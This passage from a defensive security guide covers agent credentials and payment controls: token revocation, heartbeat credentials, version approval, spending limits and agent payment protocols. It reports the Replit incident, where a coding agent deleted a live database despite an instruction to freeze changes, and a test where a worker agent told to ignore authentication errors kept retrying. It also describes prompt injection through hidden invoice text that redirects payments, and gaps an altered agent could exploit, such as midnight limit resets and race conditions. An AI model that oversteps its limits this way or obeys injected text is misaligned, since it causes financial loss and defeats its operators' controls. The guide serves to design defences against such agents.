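| 5-minute token | 5 min | 200 | 100 |
| Notice in 30 seconds, instant detection | 30 s | 20 | 20 |
| Notice in 30 seconds, measurement every minute | 90 s | 60 | 40 |

The averages for tokens assume that the agent renews its token only when the old one expires. Many programs renew early to avoid interruptions, which raises the average. If the agent renews its 15-minute token after 12 minutes, the old token has between 3 and 15 minutes left when the change happens. The average is then 9 minutes, or 360 calls, and the maximum is still 600 calls.

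These figures also hold only if altered software works at the old pace, and an attacker has no reason to keep to it. Most of an invoice agent's calls only read data, but a single payment to the wrong account can do serious damage. A short token lifetime therefore has to be combined with spending caps at the payment system.

### Ways to revoke a credential

A token's signature and expiry date don't show whether the issuer has since revoked it, so a gate needs further information, which it can get in several ways.

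A revocation list is a signed list of cancelled credentials that the issuer publishes and each gate downloads at intervals. The gate can work without contacting the issuer between downloads, but it accepts a revoked token until it next downloads the list. At the rate above, a gate that fetches the list every ten minutes could let through 400 calls made with a revoked token. The World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List is a compact version that assigns each credential a position in a long string of bits. The issuer revokes a credential by changing the bit at its position.

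With an online status check, the gate sends each token to the issuer for verification. OAuth calls this token introspection, and the equivalent for certificates is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A revocation takes effect on the next request, but every request must wait for a network round trip. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers this delay acceptable in most cases because network access is available almost everywhere. It also notes that when agents delegate to other agents and each link can be revoked separately, the delay grows with the depth of the chain. An issuer that stops responding is a harder problem, because the gate must then either refuse every agent or accept tokens it cannot check. For payments, it should refuse.

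If tokens are short-lived, the issuer can withdraw an agent's access by not renewing its token, without sending a message to the gate. An agent with a five-minute token renews it 288 times a day, so ten thousand agents put a considerable load on the issuer. If the issuer is down for more than a few minutes, every agent's token expires and it loses access.

The issuer can also send a notice to the gates. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal and technical architecture from 2026, a control service sends the revocation to a component that enforces it at the agent, and that component acknowledges receipt. Without the acknowledgement, the issuer would not know whether the notice had arrived. The revocation also cancels credentials derived from the agent's, so its sub-agents lose access without separate notices.

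The operator also has to choose what to revoke. If the operator cancels one token, the agent can still request another. Cancelling the agent's key stops one copy of the agent, and removing the manifest hash from the approved list stops every copy of that version, if the gate checks the list. None of this helps if the agent has received a long-lived secret, such as the payment system's API key. The provider that issued the secret has to revoke it, as *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) explains for credentials that owners give to a protected program.

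### Credentials that lapse when a signal stops

Lists, status checks and notices all depend on a network connection between the gate and the issuer. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working when a signal stops, so the gate needs no revocation message. Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, designed them for agents that start many sub-agents. If an operator shuts down the parent agent, its sub-agents may keep working with valid tokens. Deochake calls these zombie agents.

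The protocol works as follows:

1. The parent derives a key for each child and gives it a credential. The credential contains a hash of the parent's heartbeat public key and the child's name, so the child cannot use another parent's signal. The gate stores the parent's public key.
2. The parent divides time into intervals of Δ<sub>h</sub> seconds and signs a heartbeat, a message of about 168 bytes that contains the number of the current interval. It sends each heartbeat to its children.
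3. When a child wants access, the gate sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The gate checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that it belongs to this child's parent, and that the child's own signature is valid. It uses only its clock and the stored key.

If *W*<sub>max</sub> is the greatest age the gate accepts and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gate's, a child loses access within this time after its parent stops:

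$$W_z \le W_{\text{max}} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, children can keep making calls for at most 40 seconds after their parent stops, provided the clocks agree. The extra 10 seconds come from rounding. The children have nearly 40 seconds if the parent stops just after sending a heartbeat, and about 30 if it stops just before the next one is due. At 40 calls a minute, that allows at most 27 calls, and about 23 on average.

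Deochake measured 39.2 seconds against this limit of 40 seconds. With heartbeats every two seconds, the limit was 8 seconds and the measured time was 7.8. In another test, with three levels of agents, the gate refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, which exceeded the limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass and doesn't explain the excess. The excess is small and may reflect how often the test tried to gain access, but the result does not strictly confirm the limit.

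Deochake also tested real agents running GPT-4o-mini, stopping a parent while its five workers were making tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a separate test, a worker was told to ignore authentication errors and continue. It kept trying, but the gate refused all ten attempts it made after the heartbeat expired. Authentication added 0.71% to the running time of five typical tasks.

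Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth with a one-hour token. Against a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The paper also gives OAuth introspection a window of 15 to 60 minutes, but that is the lifetime of a token that the gate never checks with the issuer. A gate that contacts the issuer at every request refuses a revoked token immediately, as long as the connection works. Heartbeats have the advantage of limiting the window even when the connection fails.

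The drawback is that a healthy agent loses access if its heartbeats go missing. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals, with a 10-second heartbeat and a 30-second maximum age:

| Heartbeats lost | Valid requests refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

The gate refuses a running child only after the child misses four heartbeats in a row. When 10% of heartbeats are lost, that should happen 0.01% of the time, but the simulated rate was 0.15%. The difference probably comes from start-up, since a child that misses its first heartbeat has none to present. Adding those cases gives 0.12% at 10% losses and 1.20% at 30%, close to the simulated results. Random losses are therefore a minor problem once the agents are running.

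A failure of the heartbeat service itself is worse, because every agent below it stops within 40 seconds. Deochake acknowledges this is unacceptable for critical work and suggests issuing some heartbeats in advance, allowing a grace period, or sending heartbeats over two separate paths. The first two lengthen the window, although Deochake describes all three as leaving safety intact. A child with heartbeats for the next three intervals can use them after its parent has stopped, so it may keep access for about 70 seconds. Adding a second path doesn't lengthen the window. For the invoice agent, a short outage only delays some payments, so the company can accept the stricter setting.

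Three further limits affect how a company should use the method:

- A gate whose clock runs slow accepts old heartbeats. With a lag of 30 seconds, the measured window rose from 40 to 70 seconds.
- A thief with the parent's heartbeat key can keep the signal going indefinitely. Deochake therefore puts the key in secure hardware, and if it leaks anyway, someone has to tell the gates over the network.
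- Deochake suggests giving tokens a lifetime of up to 24 hours, because the heartbeat limits their use. A gate that skips the heartbeat check would then accept a token for a whole day.

Heartbeats do not detect changed software, so somebody has to notice the change and stop the parent. The time this takes is added to the window. For the invoice agent, the company could use the service that measures the agent as its parent. The service would compute the manifest hash before each heartbeat and send the heartbeat only if the hash matched. An edit to the prompt would then end the agent's access within 40 seconds, including detection time. Deochake mentions a similar extension as future work, in which each heartbeat would include a hash of the agent's authorised context.

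### Approving a version or a signer

All these methods also stop an agent that the company itself has improved. The company can approve each new hash, or it can approve a signer and accept whatever that signer releases.

Intel SGX can either withdraw access to sealed data after a code change or preserve it for updates from the same signer. A protected program can seal a secret to its own hash, called MRENCLAVE. Only identical code on the same processor can then recover the secret, so an updated program loses access unless the old version passes the secret on. The program can instead seal the secret to MRSIGNER, a hash of the program signer's public key. Any program with the same signer and product number can then recover the secret if its security version is no older than the one recorded with the secret.

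With signer approval, the invoice agent's vendor could deliver an urgent fix at night without waiting for the company, but it could also change the prompt's rule about new bank accounts without asking. A third arrangement is a signed list, in which the company identifies each approved release by number and hash. The gates need only the company's public key and the latest list.

| Event | One approved hash | Any release the vendor signs | List signed by the company |
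|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the prompt without a signature | refused | refused | refused |
| The vendor releases an urgent fix | refused until approved | admitted at once | admitted once listed |
| The vendor signs a faulty release | refused unless approved | admitted | refused unless listed |
| An attacker restores an old release | refused | admitted, unless the gate checks versions | refused once removed from the list |
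| A thief steals the vendor's signing key | refused | admits the thief's software | refused |

The signed list suits payments best, because it allows several versions at once and lets the company decide which ones to approve. Its weak point is the company's signing key, since anyone who has it can add any software to the list.

*Anumati*'s current design treats every change of hash alike, but the paper leaves open which changes are "material". It notes that a small edit to a prompt template may not affect how an agent reasons about a policy, while a new model version almost certainly does, and suggests that a later version of the design could compare the configurations. The strict rule is safer for the invoice agent, as the one-word change from "Hold" to "Flag" shows. Software can show reviewers the difference between two manifests, but it should not decide that the difference is harmless.

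### Keeping old versions out

If the gate accepts any release from the right signer, an attacker who controls the server can reinstall an old one with a known flaw. The usual defence is for the gate to refuse any release below a minimum number, which the company raises when it withdraws a version. The attacker must not be able to lower the minimum, so it should be stored with the issuer or in a hardware counter that can only go up.

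The approved list needs the same protection. Otherwise an attacker could block the latest list and give the gate last month's, which has a genuine signature but still contains the withdrawn version. Each list needs its own number and an expiry time. The gate refuses a list with a lower number than the last one it accepted, and stops admitting agents if its list expires. A one-hour expiry limits the attack to an hour, but an outage of more than an hour at the list's server would also stop the payments.

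An attacker could restore an old credential in the same way, by reusing a saved copy. To prevent this, the owner in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* encrypts the credential for an attested program in an envelope that also contains revision numbers. The program rejects any envelope with an outdated number.

A release log protects against a different kind of abuse, in which a vendor, or someone with the vendor's key, makes a special version for a single customer. The vendor must add the hash of every release to a public log that nobody can edit undetected, and the gate accepts only releases in the log. Browsers rely on similar logs for website certificates. The log usually combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so a short proof can show that it includes a given entry. The proof needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 20 hashes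 (640 bytes) for a million releases.

The log makes a secret release visible only if somebody watches for entries they do not recognise. It does not show whether a release is safe. Its operator could show different customers different versions of the log, so customers need to compare the signed hash at the top of the tree with one another. For an agent that a company builds for itself, an internal log with the same structure is enough.

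### What the Agentic JWT draft requires

Goswami's draft takes the exact-hash approach. When the agent's prompt, tools or configuration change, the agent must register again under the same name. The issuer recomputes the checksum, confirms that it differs from the previous one, and stores it with a higher version number. The issuer may keep earlier registrations for auditing, but must compare token requests only with the latest one.

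This rule allows no overlap between the old and new versions. Suppose the company runs twenty copies of the invoice agent. Once it registers a new version, the issuer rejects every copy that still has the old prompt. Their existing tokens last a few more minutes, unless the issuer cancels them, which the draft permits. The company has to replace all twenty copies in that time or accept an interruption.

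Returning to an earlier version is harder still, because the issuer must reject any checksum already in its registry. If the issuer has kept the old record, a company can't restore its own previous version unchanged. The company could get around this by adding a release number to the configuration, which would give the restored version a new checksum. The rule is meant to stop one agent from impersonating another, but the checksum includes the agent's name, so a copy under a different name has a different checksum and passes the check.

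The draft lets a company automate registration in its build system, but if every build registers itself, anyone who can change the code can also approve the change. The draft requires access control on registration, and its reference implementation requires an administrator's token. A company should keep that token out of the build system and have a person release it.

An administrator can also revoke an agent, which is supposed to invalidate all its tokens. Each token contains a registration number for this purpose. But the draft does not require the resource to check revocation status, so a gate that performs only the required checks accepts a revoked agent's token until it expires. Deochake likewise describes expiry as the default form of revocation in Agentic JWT.

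### Updating the invoice agent

Suppose the company runs release 7 of the invoice agent and wants to introduce release 8, which has a corrected prompt. It uses a signed list of approved versions and five-minute tokens, and has added the release number to the manifest. The update could go like this:

1. **Build and compare.** A developer builds release 8 and computes its manifest hash. Reviewers look at every entry that differs from release 7 and run the new version on past invoices, with payments switched off.
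2. **Approve.** The people responsible for approval sign a new list, which admits both releases from 14:00 and drops release 7 at 18:00. The company records the list in its log and sends it to the issuer and the gates.
3. **Prepare the keys.** If a TPM or a cloud key service releases the agent's key, an administrator adds the new measurement there too. Otherwise the issuer would accept release 8, but the agent would have no key to sign with.
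4. **Start one copy.** A single copy of release 8 handles a few invoices while the staff check its payments.
5. **Overlap.** The other servers switch to release 8. Copies of release 7 finish the invoices they have begun but take no new ones. The payment system refuses a second payment for the same invoice, in case both releases process it.
6. **Close.** At 18:00 the issuer stops renewing tokens for release 7, and the last ones expire by 18:05. The administrator removes the old measurement from the key service.

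*Anumati* includes the same need for an overlap among its open questions. Its current rule blocks an agent as soon as a policy's version changes, and the paper suggests letting tasks in progress finish while blocking new ones. The overlap should be short, because an attacker can use a flaw in either release while both are approved.

If release 8 makes mistakes before 18:00, the company can remove it from the list and return to release 7, which is still approved. After 18:00, the company should republish the contents of release 7 as release 9, so that the release number keeps rising and the minimum can stay in force. If the company withdrew release 7 because of a security flaw, it has to fix the flaw first or stop the agent and have staff pay the invoices.

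An emergency calls for a different order. If somebody discovers at 15:00 that release 8 is sending money to a thief, the company should act first where the money leaves:

1. The gate in front of the payment system refuses the hash of release 8, whatever tokens its copies have. The payment system holds any payments from release 8 that are still in the queue.
2. The issuer stops granting tokens to release 8 and revokes the keys of its running copies.
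3. An administrator replaces any API key or password that the agent could read.
4. The staff examine every payment since release 8 started and ask the bank to recall the false ones.
5. The company notifies the suppliers and other businesses that deal directly with the agent.

The notices to other businesses have a legal purpose. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound at common law to a third party that deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation.

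The company should keep the agent's record throughout. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes four states for it: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending release 8 stops its access but keeps the record that investigators will need. If someone deleted the record, the payment log would contain a hash that nobody could trace to a prompt.

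## Limiting what the agent can do in accounts, databases and payment systems

The approved version of the invoice agent can still pay the wrong supplier, so the company also has to limit what a request with a valid token can do. The gate in front of each resource applies these limits, which also reduce the damage altered software can do before someone revokes its token.

### Why the gate is outside the model

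Suppose an invoice contains a hidden sentence saying that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The system prompt tells the model to hold payments to new accounts. Both reach the model as text, and it may act on either one. The gate receives only a token, an account number and an amount, and it looks up the account number in a list. The hidden sentence can change the model's request but has no effect on the lookup.

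Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, write that prompt instructions cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They argue for deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same request, and for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the authority its task needs. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's agent payment protocol AP2, also requires every check to run in deterministic code, even when the party making the check uses a language model for other work.

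James Anderson set out three conditions for a gate of this kind in a 1972 study for the US Air Force:

- **Every request passes through it.** If the invoice agent also has the database password, it can go around the gate. The database should accept connections only from the gate, and the agent should have no other credential for it.
- **The agent cannot alter it.** This covers the gate's rules, its running totals and any data the rules depend on. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier database is useless if the agent can edit that database.
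- **People can check its rules.** Staff can test "refuse payments above €5,000" with two payments. They cannot test "refuse suspicious payments" in the same way if another language model decides what is suspicious. Such a model can still help if it can only hold payments for review and never release them.

The gate should also refuse anything it cannot evaluate. Under AP2, a verifier that does not recognise a limit set by the user must treat that limit as violated.

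Some rules change too often to put in a credential. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, divides the rules between a mandate and a policy engine. The mandate sets the agent's authority when the company issues the credential. The policy engine checks changing conditions, such as sanctions lists and budgets, at the moment of payment. The invoice agent's token can therefore contain its €5,000 limit, while the gate looks up how much of the budget is left.

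The working paper also suggests that checking an agent's rights and actions may be more practical than giving a fixed identity to software that keeps changing. This is a reasonable objection to relying on hashes alone, although GLEIF has an interest in promoting its own company identifiers. A payment limit applies whatever software makes the request, but it doesn't prevent thefts within the limit. The company should therefore combine it with a hash check, which can stop an altered agent before its first payment.

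### Accounts

The quickest way to let the agent read invoices is to give it a clerk's email login, but that lets it do everything the clerk can. Ibrahim and Li instead give each agent an identity of its own and let it act only under a delegation from a user. Their delegation rules add to the organisation's existing rules without replacing them. In simplified form, for a request *r*:

$$\text{allow}(r) = \text{Existing}(r) \wedge \text{Delegation}(r) \wedge \text{Scope}(r)$$

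All three must hold, so a delegation can narrow a user's permissions but never widen them. A clerk who cannot open the payroll folder cannot give an agent access to it. A delegation can also have conditions, as in the paper's example of an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. An ordinary OAuth token cannot reflect the agent leaving the network, because the token's contents stay the same after the issuer signs it, so the gate has to check the condition at each request.

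For the invoice agent's mailbox, the scope could look like this:

| Action | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Read messages in the "Invoices" folder | Yes |
| Read other folders | No |
| Send messages | Only to the accounts department |
| Create a forwarding rule | No |
| Create an API key or add another user | No |
| Change the recovery address, phone number or password | No |

An agent that can read the other folders may be able to take over other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. The restrictions in the last three rows prevent the agent from creating access that outlasts its token. For instance, a forwarding rule keeps sending mail to a thief even after the issuer has revoked all the agent's credentials.

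In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a website that enforces scopes of this kind. The user assigns each agent one of three trust levels and decides what agents at each level may access. To log in, an agent uses a secret session key to compute a keyed hash of a random number that the website displays. The website then checks each request for data against the user's settings. In the paper's example, a session lasts two hours for a highly trusted agent, one hour for a moderately trusted one, and five minutes for the least trusted. The key shows only which registered agent has logged in, so an agent keeps its trust level even if somebody edits its prompt.

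### Databases

The invoice agent looks up suppliers and never needs to change them. The database can enforce this itself. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator could write:

```sql
CREATE ROLE invoice_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, name, iban, status, subsidiary)
  ON suppliers TO invoice_agent;
ALTER TABLE suppliers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY active_suppliers ON suppliers
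  FOR SELECT TO invoice_agent
  USING (status = 'active' AND subsidiary = 'DE01');
```

The `GRANT` command lets the agent read five columns and change nothing. The policy hides the rows for inactive suppliers and for other subsidiaries. By default, PostgreSQL does not apply row-level policies to a table's owner, so the agent must not log in as that user.

An agent with read-only access can still copy every supplier's bank details. Limiting the size of each query does not prevent this, because the agent can repeat the query with a different starting point. The gate can instead offer a function that takes one supplier number and returns one record, and count how often the agent calls it. If the company has 4,000 suppliers and allows 50 lookups a day, copying the whole list takes at least 80 days. An agent that handles 300 invoices a month needs about 14 lookups per working day, so staff should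 notice if it makes 50.

Some agents have to write to a database. Staging makes this safer by having the agent add its proposed change to a separate table, where a person or a fixed program reviews it before applying it. If the agent must write directly, the database should keep the old values and mark records as deleted instead of erasing them. Backups should require credentials that the agent does not have, so that it cannot delete them.

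A case from July 2025 shows what can happen without these controls. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to the agent's reply, he could not restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

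Neither Lemkin nor Masad reported a stolen credential or altered software. The agent had valid access and would have passed a hash check. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's conversation. If he had been able to enforce it by removing the agent's write permission, the database would have rejected the deletion.

### Payees, limits and the size of a loss

The gate in front of the payment system can apply these rules to the invoice agent:

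- **Approved payees.** The account number must be on a list. Checking the supplier's name is not enough, because a common fraud changes the account number and keeps a familiar name. Someone who does not make payments adds new accounts, after calling the supplier on a number already on file.
- **Payment limits.** One limit covers each payment, and another covers the total over a period.
- **Matching records.** Each invoice must match an order and a delivery record, and the gate allows only one payment for it. This would stop the payment for goods that never arrived, which the basic rule of hash and policy let through earlier.
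- **Single-use tokens.** The token names one payee, one amount and one invoice, and the gate refuses it after the first use. A thief who copies it cannot redirect the money or pay the invoice twice.

The period limit matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the company's American subsidiary runs a copy of the agent that pays small bills of up to $500, using reusable tokens. Somebody alters the agent just after it receives a 15-minute token, which leaves time for 600 calls at the busy rate of 40 a minute. If every call is a payment to the thief and only the per-payment limit applies, the possible loss is:

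$$600 \times \$500 = \$300{,}000$$

Now add a rolling limit of $2,000, which covers any period of 24 hours. When the agent requests a payment *a* at time *t*, the gate adds up the payments *a<sub>i</sub>* that it allowed in the previous 24 hours and checks that:

$$a + \sum_{t - 24\text{h} < t_i \le t} a_i \le \$2{,}000$$

The thief's first four payments reach the limit, and the gate blocks the other 596. The loss is at most $2,000, and less if the agent has already paid genuine bills that day. Making payments faster doesn't increase the loss, but an agent that stays altered and keeps renewing its token can lose another $2,000 each day, or $60,000 in 30 days. A monthly limit would reduce that total.

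A limit that resets at midnight is weaker. If the token is valid from 23:50 to 00:05, the thief can use two days' allowances:

| Time | Payments | Total for the calendar day | Total for the previous 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:55 | 4 × $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 00:01 | 4 × $500 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The calendar rule allows all eight payments, so the thief gets $4,000 in six minutes. The rolling rule refuses the last four.

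Two programming mistakes can also let spending exceed the $2,000 limit. The first is checking the total and updating it in separate steps. If the agent has spent $1,500 and sends two $500 requests at once, the gate may check both against the old total and approve both, bringing spending to $2,500. The gate has to check and update the total in one step that no other request can interrupt. The second mistake is keeping a separate total for each copy of the agent, which would let twenty copies spend $40,000 together. The gate has to keep one total for the bank account.

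A strict limit will sometimes block payments for genuine bills, especially at the end of the month. The gate can hold these payments in a queue until a person reviews them.

### Approving an exact payment

A person's approval should apply to one exact payment, so an altered agent cannot use it for a larger amount or a different account. The gate can use SUDP's method, in which the clerk's device signs a hash of the payment and a single-use random number. For an invoice, the signed record should include the payee, account number, amount, currency, invoice number and expiry time.

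The clerk's screen must show the same fields that the signature covers. If the agent writes the summary the clerk sees, it can describe a payment to a thief's account as a routine bill. In AP2, a screen called the "trusted surface" shows the purchase and obtains the user's consent, and no language model may do any of this work.

The random number also keeps the payment details confidential. Without it, someone who sees the hash could compute hashes for likely payments until one matches. AP2 prevents this kind of guessing by hashing the purchase together with the merchant's signature, which must be of a type that includes randomness.

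Approval works only if the clerk reads the request. A clerk who approves 300 payments a month, nearly all of them genuine, is likely to stop looking closely. An attacker can make this worse by having the agent send requests until the clerk gives in. The gate should therefore require approval only for payments that need the clerk's judgment, such as when a supplier's account number has changed or an invoice is much larger than usual. If 12 of the 300 payments need it, the clerk gets about three requests a week. For a changed account number, the screen can show the old and new numbers and require the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the change by phone. The gate should also suspend an agent that repeats a request the clerk has refused.

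### How Google's AP2 works

Companies have begun to build similar controls into public payment systems. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents pay on users' behalf. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. Work on the specification now continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

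AP2 is based on mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and to the merchant's payment processor. A purchase with the user present works as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and prices.
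2. The agent prepares both mandates, and each includes a hash of the signed checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user. If the user approves, it signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
5. The merchant checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate against the same hash. It and the merchant then return signed receipts.

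If anyone changes the price after the user approves it, the hashes no longer match. The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence in a dispute. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates, requires the signature on the checkout mandate to cover the merchant's signature too, so neither side can easily deny the terms.

The user can also give instructions in advance, such as to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The user then approves "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant and the credential provider check the purchase against the limits. AP2 defines limits on merchants, items, amounts, total budget, payment dates and the number and frequency of payments.

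Unless the user has authorised repeated payments, an agent is not allowed to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. But an altered agent can ignore that rule. Under AP2, credential providers, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but are not required to, so a company that relies on these limits should choose a provider that does.

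The units are also inconsistent. The rules for the amount limit require whole cents, but the example next to them gives a maximum of `100.50`. The budget limit has no stated unit, and its example is `1000.00`. If the user's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the credential provider reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000.

The payee field in AP2 contains an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no bank account number. That is enough for a card payment to an online shop. When the invoice agent pays by bank transfer, however, the main danger is a false account number for a real supplier, and the payee field can't be used to detect it.

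AP2 does not check the agent's software either. According to its documentation, AP2 is designed to constrain agents without requiring them to be trustworthy, and it leaves identifying them to the shopping protocol. An altered agent that still has its key can make any purchase within the limits. AP2 allows new types of limit, so the company could define one that requires an approved manifest hash. However, any merchant or provider that did not support the new type would have to refuse the purchase.

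### How Visa's and Mastercard's systems work

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. In the basic check described in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its web request, and the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that the merchant or its network provider checks the signature against a registry of agents that Visa has approved.

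According to Visa's announcement, a request can indicate that a trusted agent wants to view or buy a particular product, whether the consumer has an account with the merchant, and how the consumer will pay. The signature alone does not show that the user asked for the product, because the agent signs the request.

*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and verifies each agent before it may make payments on the network. The agent then pays with an "agentic token", a changing credential that replaces the card details and identifies the payment as made by an agent. Merchants can recognise approved agents through Web Bot Auth, a standard for signed web requests. The agent can enter its token in an ordinary card form, so a small shop doesn't have to rewrite its checkout.

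Merchants that build a closer connection can also receive data about what the consumer wanted, including the basket's contents, spending limits and the period in which the purchase is valid. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, an open-source specification. If the consumer is present, Verifiable Intent confirms that they approved the basket and the payment, according to The Paypers. If the agent acts alone, it gives the merchant information it can use to decide whether to ask for another confirmation.

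| System | Evidence about the user | Evidence about the agent | Evidence about the purchase | Check of the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed approval of the purchase or of limits on it | Possession of the key in the open mandate, if the user is absent | Hash of the checkout that the merchant signed | None |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether the merchant knows the consumer | Signature from an approved agent's key | The agent's stated purpose | None described |
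| Mastercard Agent Pay | Intent data, and approval through Verifiable Intent | Registration and agentic token | Basket, limits and validity period | Verification at registration, with no later measurement described |

AP2 gives the most detailed evidence of what the user allowed, while the card networks do more to establish which agent is making the request. A merchant could use both kinds of check, and Fourez describes Mastercard's framework as compatible with other agent protocols. But under any of these systems, an approved agent can still use its key after its prompt has been edited.

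The company can close much of this gap without requiring any changes from the merchant. If a TPM or a cloud key service releases the agent's signing key only to software with an approved measurement, a valid signature also indicates that approved software was loaded.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that are each allowed:

| Action | Followed by | Result |
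|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier database | Send an email | The supplier list leaves the company |
| Change a supplier's account number | Pay that supplier | The money goes to a thief on the approved list |
| Request a password reset | Read the mailbox | The agent takes over another account |
| Pay €490 | Pay €490 again, many times | The payments avoid an approval rule that starts at €500 |

Each gate checks requests to a single resource, so the gates may miss a harmful combination of requests. For example, the database gate allows a change to an account number, and the payment gate later allows a payment to the new number because it is on the approved list.

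The best protection is separation of duties, an old accounting rule under which nobody who can edit the supplier list can also pay suppliers. The company should treat an agent and its sub-agents as one user. Otherwise, the agent could have one sub-agent edit the list and another make the payment. Rolling limits cap the total paid over a period, so splitting a payment into smaller ones doesn't avoid them.

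Other combinations need a rule about the order of actions. The gates could share a log and refuse outgoing email once the agent has read the supplier database. GLEIF notes that shared or compatible records may be necessary when several agents contribute to one result. Rules about order can also block useful work, because an agent that has looked up a supplier could no longer email that supplier about a missing invoice number. A narrower rule would let the agent send a fixed form letter to the address on file.

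Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. An agent with *n* permitted actions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different actions, which is 45 pairs for ten actions and 780 for forty, before counting longer sequences. Ibrahim and Li add that agents can come up with actions nobody listed when setting the agents' scope. Removing tools the agent does not need makes the review much shorter and also protects against combinations the reviewers miss.

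### Cryptocurrency wallets

A bank can hold a suspicious transfer or freeze an account. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with cryptocurrency are more dangerous because nobody can freeze an account or reverse a transaction on a blockchain. Anyone with the private key to an address can spend the money there, and the network carries out the payment without a central authority. Some stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can be frozen. The companies that issue the two largest, USDT and USDC, can freeze tokens at a given address, but this comes too late if a thief has already exchanged them for something else.

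Institutions keep some control over cryptocurrency where people exchange it for ordinary money, and in custodial wallets, where a company holds its customers' keys. Marino and Juels point out that an agent can avoid these controls by using a poorly regulated exchange or a mixer (a service that hides where money came from).

A company that gives its agent cryptocurrency therefore has to set up its own payment controls. It could use a custodial wallet whose operator enforces a list of approved payees and a rolling spending limit. It could also put the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. The agent's key would let it request payments from the contract but not withdraw the money directly.

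A smart contract meets Anderson's conditions unusually well. Every payment must go through it, the agent cannot change its code, and anyone can inspect its rules if the company publishes them. But the company cannot correct a mistake in the code either. Marino and Juels call for kill switches in smart contracts, and the company would have to include one before putting the contract on the blockchain. Whoever controls the switch can stop every payment, so the switch's key needs at least as much protection as the agent's key.

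The contract checks a signature, but the signature doesn't show which software produced it, so the hash check has to happen earlier, when the agent asks to use its key. If the agent has the unrestricted key to an ordinary wallet, the wallet's balance is the only firm limit on the loss. A company that can accept a loss of $2,000 should keep no more than that in the wallet and have a person refill it.

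## What the checks stop and what they miss

Several people who design credential systems for agents have tested their own systems against simulated attacks. Their checks on an agent's model, tools and prompt reliably stop an attacker who changes one of those components, but do little against an attacker who changes only what the agent reads.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports the most detailed results. Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, designed the system and ran the tests themselves. They simulated eight university-like organisations, each with five agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. The attacks involved only two of these organisations.

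Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks in five wordings each and ran every wording three times on five models, for 75 trials per attack. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these are small models from 2024, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. Five judge models read each transcript and voted on whether the attack had failed. They agreed on 96% of their votes, but four of them were also under test, so those four sometimes graded their own transcripts.

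The tests began with no defence and added four layers, one at a time:

1. Identity: whoever sends a request must sign it with a private key.
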